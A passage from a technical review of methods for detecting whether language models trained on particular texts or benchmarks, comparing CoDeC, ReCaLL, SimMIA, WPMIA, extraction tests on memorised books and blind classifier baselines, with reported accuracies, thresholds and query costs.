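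The mixture of text types also put the baselines at a disadvantage. Loss is not a sensible way to compare a repetitive log with a varied web page, so CoDeC's lead here is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on datasets that all contain the same type of text.

### What changes during training

Zawalski and colleagues used OLMo 7B's public checkpoints to follow the scores through training. The untrained model scored about 50% on every dataset, because context moved its predictions at random. Scores then fell towards zero within the first 1,000 steps as the model learned to use context, although the score for one code dataset fell only to 33%. Scores for the training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then changed little through the end of training at step 477,000.

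The same datasets scored low early in training and high later, so the texts alone do not explain their high final scores. But the scores were already near their final values at step 10,000, when the model had completed only about 2% of its training. If the data came in random order and mostly in a single pass, the model had not yet been trained on about 98% of the texts that CoDeC sampled, so these scores could not have depended on training on those particular texts.

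Fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that training raises the score. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 models on ten datasets, and the CoDeC score for the dataset rose above 90% every time. The dataset was the same before and after, so a difference in the kind of text cannot explain the increase. Scores also rose after fine-tuning on a benchmark mixed with several parts of the Pile, which is closer to how a benchmark would enter pretraining data.

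They then fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The score became high both for the MMLU questions in the fine-tuning data and for MMLU questions the model had not been trained on. It stayed high when they cropped the questions to a quarter of their length. Scores rose modestly on other question-answering benchmarks and did not rise on books. Training on paraphrases of a benchmark also produced a high score on the original.

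CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a distribution of texts, meaning their shared format, style and subject matter. Zawalski and colleagues present this as an advantage because it catches paraphrased and synthetic copies that a search for matching text would miss. It is a drawback for an evaluator who needs to know whether the test questions leaked, because a model trained only on a benchmark's official training questions, which is usually legitimate, could also get a high CoDeC score on the test questions.

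*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that does separate these cases. It measures the gap between a model's results on original questions and on paraphrases, then subtracts the same gap for a clean model. Two models fine-tuned only on training questions had a corrected gap of −0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Models fine-tuned on leaked test questions averaged +0.187, with a standard deviation of 0.146. This audit would probably miss a model trained on paraphrases of the test questions, whereas CoDeC would flag it.

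### Telling two halves of one dataset apart

The most direct way to test CoDeC is to compare texts a model trained on with held-out texts from the same source. Zarzecki and colleagues did this with Pythia and several parts of the Pile. The table gives CoDeC scores for general web pages (Common Crawl) and proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl).

| Pythia parameters | Web pages, trained on | Web pages, held out | Parliament, trained on | Parliament, held out |
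|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 88% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| 1.4 billion | 86% | 84% | 94% | 97% |
| 2.8 billion | 87% | 84% | 96% | 97% |
| 6.9 billion | 86% | 86% | 97% | 98% |

Every score is above 80%, and the held-out parliamentary texts scored higher than the training texts on all four models. Across four parts of the Pile, CoDeC classified all 32 combinations of model and text as training data, and was wrong on half of them. LLM Dataset Inference, which combines many membership scores and compares the suspect texts with matched unseen ones, got 28 of the 32 right. A tester who has matched unseen texts should use LLM Dataset Inference, because CoDeC cannot distinguish training texts from held-out texts from the same source.

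CoDeC was no more reliable on OLMo 2, whose developers used the training questions of GSM8K after pretraining and kept the test questions for evaluation. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the training questions scored 56%, while the unseen test questions scored above 80%. Llama-PLLuM, a Polish chat model, scored 93% on one of its fine-tuning datasets and 92% on held-out examples. CoDeC also missed some training data, giving two MedGemma models 0% on training questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset that Zarzecki and colleagues count as part of the models' training data.

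Qwen 2.5 is an exception. Its developers reported including GSM8K's training questions, except any that overlapped heavily with the test questions. In tests by Zawalski and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions. Familiarity with the format should have raised both scores, so CoDeC can apparently respond to particular items too. The model may have seen the training questions many times, or in many variants, but the number of repetitions is not public. A large gap between two comparable parts of a dataset is informative, while similar scores do not show that the model saw both parts or neither.

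### Why context lowers the likelihood of familiar text

Zawalski and colleagues give four reasons why CoDeC works:

1. A model that has trained on a dataset already knows its style, vocabulary and structure, so another example adds little.
2. The context interferes with sequences of words that the model has memorised.
3. Context acts like a short round of fine-tuning, which helps less when the model has already learned the dataset.
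4. The model has overfitted to its training texts, so a small disturbance easily makes its predictions worse.

Familiarity with the dataset's style fits the evidence best, because it accounts for the high scores on unseen MMLU questions, held-out parts of the Pile and texts that OLMo had not yet been trained on. This explanation agrees with *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), which found that single-text tests performed close to guessing on pretraining data and suggested that models may learn distributions of data instead of memorising individual texts. But if familiarity only meant that an example added nothing new, the log-likelihood would stay the same, and CoDeC counts only items whose log-likelihood falls.

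This explanation still needs a reason for the LL to fall slightly, and irrelevant context can provide one. Zawalski and colleagues found that 37% of unseen MMLU questions became less likely after other MMLU questions, compared with 85% after random text from the Pile. As with ReCaLL, unrelated context can lower the LL without any memorisation. Once a model knows a dataset's style, a random item from that dataset may be little more useful as context than unrelated text. The LL of most items would then fall slightly, and the CoDeC score would be high.

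The idea that context disrupts memorisation is harder to reconcile with the results. In one example that Zawalski and colleagues plotted, nearly every word of a physics abstract from the Pile became less likely when it followed another physics abstract. Disruption would produce this pattern, but the held-out texts also get high scores, and the model could not have memorised them. Another experiment suggests that the disruption is weak. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Pythia 410M gave almost no attention to the context on the three problems examined, yet its CoDeC score was 100%.

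Zawalski and colleagues plotted the model's confidence as they added in-context examples and, separately, as they fine-tuned it. The curves nearly coincided at a learning rate of about 0.00003. This suggests that the two processes work alike, but the researchers tried several learning rates, and different processes can affect confidence in similar ways. If the comparison holds, "less left to learn" may just be another description of familiarity with the dataset.

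The evidence for overfitting comes from the same experiment, in which even small updates reduced confidence on training datasets, while confidence on unseen datasets improved at high learning rates. Zawalski and colleagues infer that training texts lie in narrow minima, where any small change to the model increases the loss, but they did not measure the shape of these minima directly. Overfitting to individual texts cannot explain high scores on texts outside the training data, although a model might overfit to a dataset's general style.

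### Scores on public benchmarks

Zawalski and colleagues also ran CoDeC on more than 40 models whose training data is mostly undisclosed. Few scores exceeded 80%, but some models stood out from the rest on particular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Highest-scoring model | Score | Highest score from another developer | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84% | 66% | 0% |
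| AIME 2025 | Devstral Small | 82% | 69% | 3% |
| RewardBench v1 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 76% | 39% | 19% |
| HellaSwag, test questions | Phi-4-mini-instruct | 72% | 13% | 11% |

The HellaSwag result stands out most, although it is below the 80% warning level. Microsoft's three Phi models scored between 64% and 72% on the test questions, and no other developer's model scored above 13%. The Phi training data probably contained text that closely resembled HellaSwag, but the scores are not enough to tell whether that text was the test questions, the training questions or synthetic imitations.

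The AIME scores are weaker evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, which took place after its training data was collected, but only 41% on AIME 2024. Each set has 30 problems, so part of the difference is noise, but a model can score around 60% on AIME without having trained on the problems.

A model can score high on a dataset's questions without scoring high on the answers. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 80% on the problem statements and 26% on the solutions. Testers should score the two separately, because familiarity with a question's wording does not by itself inflate accuracy.

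Zawalski and colleagues tried to control for the kind of text by comparing problems from different years of an annual mathematics competition. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points higher for years before the model's cutoff than for later years. This gap is in the expected direction but far smaller than the one between training datasets and unrelated unseen data. The older problems had also been online for longer, and nobody outside the developers knows which ones the models trained on.

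A newer leaderboard on the project page covers more than 60 models. In it, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) give Llama 4 Scout a score of 88% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 87% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v5. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 87% and 81% on the same benchmarks. These scores are a reason to look more closely at the training data, but they don't prove that it contained the benchmarks.

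### Reading a score

In the paper, a score above 80% is a warning, a score below 60% is no evidence of contamination, and anything between is ambiguous. The project page widens the ambiguous range to 40% to 80%. A score of 50% is therefore ambiguous by the project page's thresholds but no evidence of contamination by the paper's, so a report should state which it follows.

Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. These were usually similar to the training data or so diverse that a random context item had little to do with the target. Zawalski and colleagues demonstrated the effect of diversity by mixing mathematics problems, instructions, a system log and a meeting transcript. Each scored below 20% separately, but the mixture scored between 37% and 57% on four models. Repetition lowers the score, and a dataset of copies of one text scores 0% even if the model trained on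 it, because the context always contains the target text.

For a benchmark with many subjects, a tester could choose a context item similar to the target. When Zawalski and colleagues tried this, the score fell from 37% to 0.5% for unseen MMLU questions and from 84% to 53% for text from the Pile. The gap between the datasets remained, but the score for the training data was now well below the 80% warning level. The published thresholds therefore apply only to randomly chosen context.

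Comparing several models on the same items is more informative than using a fixed threshold. One should be older than the benchmark and, if possible, similar in size and design to the model under test. In the worked example, 82% would be a strong sign of familiarity if the older model scored 15%. If it scored 60%, much of the 82% could be due to the dataset itself rather than familiarity with it.

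Size matters because larger models tend to score lower even when they have trained on the same dataset. Both model families below used GSM8K's training questions:

| Model family | Parameters | CoDeC score on GSM8K training questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 86% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 56% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 68% |
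| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 45% |

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely more on general ability and less on memorisation. A low score does not show that a large model was not trained on a dataset. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 both score below 60% on questions that their developers say they used in training.

The same caution applies to Zarzecki and colleagues' conclusion that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training questions. CoDeC gave these models consistently lower scores than the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models, and LLM Dataset Inference did not flag them either. Zawalski and colleagues also found low scores, between 8% and 15%, for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The two tests agree, which makes the conclusion plausible, but OLMo 2 scored almost as low, at 17%,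 after training on GSM8K's training questions.

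## Tests that use the model's output text instead of its probabilities

ReCaLL and CoDeC both need token probabilities. A tester who can see only the model's output text can give the model the opening of a text and compare its continuation with the true remainder. A match can be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage, but this test misses most training data. The tester can instead estimate the probabilities by sampling the next word many times at each position, which gives a score for any text but takes hundreds of queries per text.

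### Completing a passage

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave models openings of 50 to 500 tokens from the models' training data and counted a passage as extracted if the model continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. They mainly used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each passage has a single yes-or-no result.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has almost entirely memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-token continuation of which Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding took a different one and the output diverged from there. Given the correct token, the model would have produced the rest without error. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each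 step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens in one attempt.

If p is the probability of reproducing the remainder in one attempt, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 16.2%, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.838¹⁰, or 83%. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success rises quickly as p falls:

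| Probability of success in one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16.2% | 17 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Measuring p reliably takes many more attempts than getting one match. When p is 0.1%, it takes about 100,000 attempts, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). That many attempts would produce about 100 matches, with a standard error of about 10.

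A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p from a single pass, without sampling. For a remainder of m tokens, p = e^(m × LL), where LL is the average log-probability of those tokens after the opening. Sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens changes p somewhat. To reach a p of 0.1% over 50 tokens, the model must give each token a probability of about 87% on average, which is an LL of −0.14.

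Most members fall far short of this. If a 50-token remainder had the same LL as text A, −1.6, its p would be e⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. Training that raised the LL from −1.9 to −1.6 would have made the remainder about three million times more probable. A likelihood test might detect that change, but a completion test could not, because no realistic number of attempts would produce the remainder.

### Matches and failures as evidence

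In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues took a 100-token window every ten characters and calculated the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. The table shows how much of each book is covered by 50-token endings with at least a given probability. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
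|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A tester who tried a few passages of *Sandman Slim* on Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly get no match, even though the model trained on the book. Across Books3, only about 0.6% of passages reached a p of 0.1% with this model. If a tester starts with even odds that such a model trained on a passage, and treats a chance match as impossible, a p below 0.1% lowers the probability of membership only from 50% to 49.85% (0.994 / 1.994).

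The length of the opening also affects the result. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Chat models may also fail to reproduce memorised text because they learn to reply to a text instead of continuing it, and because developers often train them not to reproduce training data. A refusal or a summary is therefore not evidence that a text is a non-member.

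A long match is much stronger evidence because long matches rarely occur by chance. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on novels published after Llama 3.1's training. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every remainder except those from the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability at least a trillion times smaller than their 0.1% threshold.

Those exceptions are the main source of false matches. Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. A match on a quotation, copyright notice or software licence shows at most that the model trained on that wording somewhere. A model may be able to complete formulaic text, such as a counting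 sequence, without having trained on that exact wording.

A tester can reduce these errors by choosing passages with names, figures or phrases that a reader could not predict, and by searching the web for other copies. The tester should also run the same test on similar passages that the model cannot have trained on. This control matters most when the remainder is short, since a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability completes ten tokens correctly about 35% of the time.

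### Near matches and partial memorisation

An exact-match test counts a continuation with one changed comma as a failure. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact remainder. Including two slightly different versions, one of which was the greedy continuation, raised the total probability to 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues could extract 1.42% of sequences from OLMo 2 32B with exact matching and 2.57% when they allowed a small number of token changes.

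They found these near matches with beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original gives a lower bound on the probability of a near match. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. A tester who can see only the output text has to count near matches among ordinary samples. Allowing more changes makes chance matches more likely, so the tester should use the same tolerance on the control texts.

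Chen and Shokri measure partial memorisation in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* by counting the tokens in a remainder that are not the model's top prediction, given the correct text up to that point. The passage that Pythia 12B failed to complete has one such token in 50. For Pythia 6.9B and remainders of ten tokens, 10.5% of training passages had none and 18.7% had one or two. More than 40% of the GitHub code had none, while posts from the forum Hacker News mostly had four to six.

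These figures do not measure memorisation alone, because Chen and Shokri tested only members, and a model can often predict ten tokens of code without having trained on them. Chen and Shokri also recovered some passages with one or two misses by choosing, at each step, the token whose probability was highest relative to its probability under a smaller reference model. Like beam search, that method needs token probabilities.

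### Training a model to reconstruct the text

A tester with the model's weights can train it further to bring out what it has memorised. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, do this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Their method, ADRA, works as follows:

1. Give the model the opening of each candidate text and sample several continuations.
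2. Compare each continuation with the true remainder and with remainders taken from other candidates. The reward is the highest similarity, measured by shared words or phrases.
3. Update the model to favour continuations with high rewards, and repeat.
4. Sample new continuations from the updated model. The more closely they resemble the true remainder, the more likely the text is to be a member.

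The method assumes that the model can learn to reconstruct members more easily than non-members. The remainders from other texts weaken the supervision, since rewarding the true remainder too strongly could teach the model the non-members as well. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates instead, the AUC fell as training went on. A variant called ADRA+ uses a likelihood baseline to set the true remainder's weight in the reward.

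| Test | How members and non-members differ | ADRA+ | Sampling without further training | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard, Qwen2-7B | versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after a cutoff | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Tulu 2 7B | random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.602 |
| AIME problems, Tulu 2 7B | 2021–2024 against 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers, Olmo 3 7B | papers from the training data against later ones | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.374 |

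ADRA+ has the highest AUC in every row, but its best results come from sets where the two groups differ clearly in date. The random split of olympiad problems gives the fairest comparison. On that split, a score that used the model Tulu 2 was built from as its reference reached 0.703 without any reinforcement learning. For both the olympiad and the AIME problems, Yin and colleagues had fine-tuned Tulu 2 on the members shortly before the test. The result for Wikipedia articles, where the model saw the members during pretraining, is only modestly above chance.

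### SimMIA: sampling one word at a time

Before 2026, tests that used a model's output to score a text usually measured partial overlap between the two. SaMIA, a test by Kaneko and colleagues, gives the model the first half of a text, samples several continuations and averages the share of words or phrases they have in common with the true second half. On the 32-word texts in WikiMIA, its average AUC over four models was only 0.575.

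Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out that a long continuation drifts. Once the model chooses a different word, it predicts everything after that from its own text instead of the original. Their test, SimMIA, returns to the original text at every position:

1. Split the target into words. Starting with the second word, give the model the true text so far and sample the next word N times. Yi and Li used 100 samples for open-weight models and 10 for commercial ones.
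2. Compare each sampled word with the true word by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The similarity is (cos + 1) / 2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Average it over the samples to get s.
3. Repeat the sampling with a prefix of seven non-members in front of the text, to get a second value of s for each word.
4. Divide the second value by the first at each position, average the ratios over the text and reverse the sign.

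As in ReCaLL, the prefix should disrupt the predictions more for a member than for a non-member, which lowers the ratio and raises the final score. On 32-word WikiMIA texts, SimMIA had an average AUC of 0.717, while ReCaLL, which uses real probabilities, had 0.852. With Pythia-6.9B, SimMIA's AUC was 0.701. It fell to 0.558 when Yi and Li sampled whole continuations instead of single words, and to 0.574 when they left out the prefix.

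A version that counts only exact matches did better on WikiMIA, with an average AUC of 0.775, but worse on MIMIR. A small set of samples often contains no exact match. For example, the third token of text A has a probability of 1.8%, so it appears at least once in ten samples about 17% of the time and in 100 samples about 84% of the time. When it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero.

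### What the SimMIA prefix responds to

Yi and Li also ran the missing comparison from the discussion of GitHub prefixes, in which the prefix comes from Wikipedia but not from the same period as WikiMIA's non-members. They took non-member prefixes from the Pile texts in MIMIR and tested them on the same WikiMIA targets with Pythia-6.9B:

| Non-member prefix | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
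|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Wikipedia text from the Pile | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| arXiv papers from the Pile | 0.576 | 0.526 | 0.597 |
| GitHub code from the Pile | 0.560 | 0.538 | 0.513 |
| None | 0.574 | 0.537 | 0.570 |

Yi and Li describe all three replacements as out-of-domain, but the first comes from the same website as the targets. That replacement still reduced the AUC to chance, whereas ReCaLL kept most of its accuracy with outside Wikipedia text written after the model's cutoff. These results suggest that the prefix has to come from the same period as the non-members, and that much of its benefit on WikiMIA comes from dates. The two experiments used different scores and different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

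Yi and Li also tested whether every target needs the same prefix. Xie and colleagues had found that one shared prefix was much better than choosing the most similar texts for each target, but their pool included members. When Yi and Li chose only from non-members, the most similar texts reached an AUC of 0.777 at 32 words, compared with 0.701 for the shared prefix, and 0.779 compared with 0.754 at 64 words. At 128 words the shared prefix was slightly better. The gains at 32 and 64 words may also come from dates, because recent targets can have closer matches among recent non-members than older targets can.

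### WPMIA: estimating a likelihood from samples

Niu and colleagues keep the word-by-word sampling but turn the samples into an estimate of the text's log-likelihood. Their test, WPMIA, gives each sampled word a weight of

e^((cos − 1) / τ)

and averages the weights to estimate the probability of the true word. This weighting function is called a kernel. An exact match has a weight of 1, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the meanings diverge. Niu and colleagues used 0.2 for most tests and 0.1 for commercial models.

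Suppose the true word is "house" and ten samples contain "house" three times, "cottage" four times and "river" three times. With invented cosines of 0.7 for "cottage" and 0.2 for "river", the methods give:

| Method | Weight of "house" | Weight of "cottage" | Weight of "river" | Average over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| SimMIA | 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
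| WPMIA, τ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| WPMIA, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |

SimMIA gives "river" more than half the weight of the correct word, so its averages vary little between good and bad predictions. WPMIA stays close to the share of exact matches but gives some credit for near misses. It also reduces the score less when no sample is correct. Niu and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to each estimate to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Under exact matching, a word that no sample matches would therefore have a log-probability of −18.4, enough to lower the average of a 32-word text by 0.58. Under WPMIA with τ at 0.2, ten unrelated words with a cosine of 0 would give −5.

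WPMIA then averages the estimated log-probabilities over the text. It does this for the text alone (L₀), after a prefix of non-members (L_N) and after a prefix of members (L_M), and combines them as

WPMIA(x) = (L_N − L_M) / L₀

This test is Con-ReCall with γ = 1 and estimated likelihoods in place of real ones, so it also needs known members and performs worse when prefix texts are mislabelled.

The order of the calculation matters a great deal. If all 100 samples at a position are correct, the estimated log-probability there is almost exactly zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous ratio that swamps the other words. Averaging over the text before dividing avoids this. Niu and colleagues compared the options on WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B and 100 samples:

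| Score | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Non-member prefix | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Both prefixes | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.847 |
| Both prefixes, dividing word by word | 0.514 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

For the 64-word texts, real probabilities gave an AUC of 0.600 for loss and 0.898 for ReCaLL. Using sampling instead lowered the AUC by about five points without a prefix and 13 points with a non-member prefix.

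On MIMIR, where both groups come from the Pile, WPMIA did no better than loss, the simplest baseline. With Pythia 6.9B, its average AUC over seven types of text was 0.731, compared with 0.744 for loss and 0.732 for ReCaLL. WPMIA nearly matched these baselines using only the model's output text, while they used its real probabilities, but the two prefixes did not give WPMIA the advantage they gave it on WikiMIA.

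### Results on commercial models

Older benchmarks do not work for current commercial models, because companies withdraw old versions and the new ones may have trained on the supposed non-members. Yi and Li therefore built WikiMIA-25, whose members are Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016 and whose non-members are about events added between March and September 2025. To limit costs, both teams tested a subset of 120 members and 120 non-members of 32 words each, with ten samples per word. They instructed the chat models to return only the next word or punctuation mark.

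The table compares WPMIA with SimMIA on three commercial models from 2025. SimMIA has two results because Niu and colleagues reran it for their own comparison.

| Model | WPMIA, AUC | WPMIA, TPR at 5% FPR | SimMIA, AUC reported by Yi and Li | SimMIA, AUC reported by Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | 0.754 | 0.741 |
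| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% | 0.867 | 0.605 |

These results show that a score computed only from output text can separate the two groups, at least on GPT-5-Chat. They do not show how much of the separation is due to memorisation, because the gap of about nine years makes the groups easier to tell apart even without it. In the same comparison on GPT-5-Chat, the exact-match version of SimMIA performed about as well as WPMIA, with an AUC of 0.906 and a higher TPR of 73.3%.

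The two SimMIA results for Claude-4.5-Haiku, 0.867 and 0.605, are hard to reconcile. At this sample size, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 or less, so the choice of texts alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.26. An unannounced update is also less likely to be the cause, because Yi and Li used a dated version of the model. The teams may have used different prefixes or sampling settings. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure reliably indicates how the method would perform on that model.

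Results for the open-weight models in the same test show how much less accurate text-only tests can be. On Qwen3-8B-Base, WPMIA had an AUC of 0.659, while ReCaLL reached 0.910 with real probabilities. Even partial access to probabilities helps. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, but not for text the tester supplies. When Yi and Li used the returned log-probabilities to weight the words sampled from GPT-4.1-mini, SimMIA's AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.937.

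### How many queries a test takes

WPMIA needs one query for every word, sample and context. For a 32-word text with ten samples and three contexts, that is

32 × 10 × 3 = 960 queries

SimMIA needs about two-thirds as many, because it uses two contexts. Each query is also much longer than the target alone, because a prefix of seven 32-word texts adds 224 words. Punctuation marks count as words, which raises the total slightly.

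Niu and colleagues sent about 240,000 requests to each commercial model. The whole test cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat and $241 for Claude-4.5-Haiku, a little over a dollar per text for each model. It cost $78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, about a third of a dollar per text. GPT-5-Chat took more than three and a half minutes per text, even with 32 requests running at once.

Ten samples are also too few to get the best from the method. Niu and colleagues repeated the WikiMIA test on Pythia-6.9B with five random seeds and got these average AUCs:

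| Samples per word | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words | Queries for a 32-word text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.717 | 0.676 | 960 |
| 20 | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.721 | 1,920 |
| 50 | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 4,800 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.863 | 6,720 |
| 100 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 9,600 |

The gains level off at around 70 samples, which would cost about $8 per text on GPT-5-Chat at the prices above, or $800 for 100 texts. The results for small numbers of samples are uncertain, since two comparisons in the same paper give different AUCs, 0.718 and 0.813, for 20 samples on the 32-word texts. A tester with a limited budget should therefore try the planned number of samples on labelled texts before paying to test the rest.

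## Comparing prefix scores with baselines on matched texts

WikiMIA's members are at least six years older than its non-members, so a method can do well on it by telling old text from new. Names, subjects and phrasing change over time, and a model's probabilities reflect those changes whether or not it trained on a particular article. Shi and colleagues list several other benchmarks with the same flaw. StackMIA splits posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites by date, and PatentMIA does the same with Chinese patents. WikiMIA-24 replaces WikiMIA's non-members with articles from after March 2024, which widens the age gap.

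### Blind classifiers

A blind classifier guesses membership from the text alone, without querying the language model. It usually counts the words in each text and learns from labelled examples which words are more common among members. The tester divides the labelled texts into five parts, trains the classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every text has a score. If members and non-members differ only in membership, the AUC should be close to 0.5. An AUC well above 0.5 means the texts also differ in some way that a membership test could exploit without detecting memorisation.

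In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that such classifiers can outperform membership tests on the tests' own benchmarks. Xie and colleagues responded by comparing ReCaLL with a text classifier on WikiMIA and two other datasets split by date:

| Dataset | Text classifier, AUC | ReCaLL, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.952 |
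| Temporal Wiki | 0.799 | 0.812 |
| Temporal arXiv | 0.756 | 0.760 |

The WikiMIA figure is higher than ReCaLL's typical result. It equals the best single result in the paper's main experiments, from LLaMA-13B on 64-word texts, while the averages over six models were between 0.900 and 0.913.

The objection still applies despite ReCaLL's small leads on the other two datasets. The classifier separates the texts by date about as well, so ReCaLL could reach the same AUC by responding to dates alone. ReCaLL's AUC also falls along with the classifier's, from WikiMIA to Temporal Wiki to Temporal arXiv. This would be expected if both methods relied on the same differences, but three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

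ReCaLL has the advantage of needing only a few known non-members, whereas the classifier is trained on labelled examples of both members and non-members. But a language model already has a lot of information about how writing differs between periods, so it may need fewer examples to separate texts by period. Xie and colleagues describe the relation between the two approaches as an open question.

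A better reply would show that ReCaLL can separate texts that the classifier cannot. A tester could pair each member with a non-member that has nearly the same classifier score, then count how often ReCaLL ranks the member higher. They could also run ReCaLL on a newer model that trained on both the old and the new articles. If ReCaLL still separated the old articles from the new ones, it would be detecting something other than membership.

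### Results on MIMIR

MIMIR largely avoids the date problem because both groups come from the same sources in the Pile. Xie and colleagues ran ReCaLL on five Pythia models, using the version of MIMIR that filters non-members by their shared 13-grams, which are sequences of 13 consecutive tokens. These are the average AUCs over seven types of text:

| Score | 160M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
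| Loss | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| zlib | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.548 |
| Min-K% | 0.525 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.559 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.524 | 0.537 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.585 |
| Reference model | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.585 |
| ReCaLL | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.565 |

With Pythia-6.9B, ReCaLL beat the loss baseline by 0.28 on the 32-word texts in WikiMIA but by only 0.014 on MIMIR. On the three larger models, ReCaLL was also less accurate than Min-K%++ and the reference-model baseline.

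ReCaLL's average AUC was 0.010 to 0.016 higher than that of loss at every model size, which could be a small real effect. But Xie and colleagues chose the number of shots that worked best on the test texts, and loss has no setting to tune. On WikiMIA, this choice raised ReCaLL's AUC by about 0.02. Code from GitHub raises all the averages. With Pythia-6.9B, ReCaLL's AUC was 0.742 on code and averaged 0.528 over the other six types of text, compared with 0.728 and 0.513 for loss.

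MIMIR may underestimate how well all these methods work. Its filter accepts a text as a non-member even if up to 80% of the text's 13-grams appear in the training data. Shi and colleagues note that the overlap exceeds 30% in every domain measured. A working test should score a text that is largely in the training data like a member, so labelling that text a non-member lowers the test's AUC.

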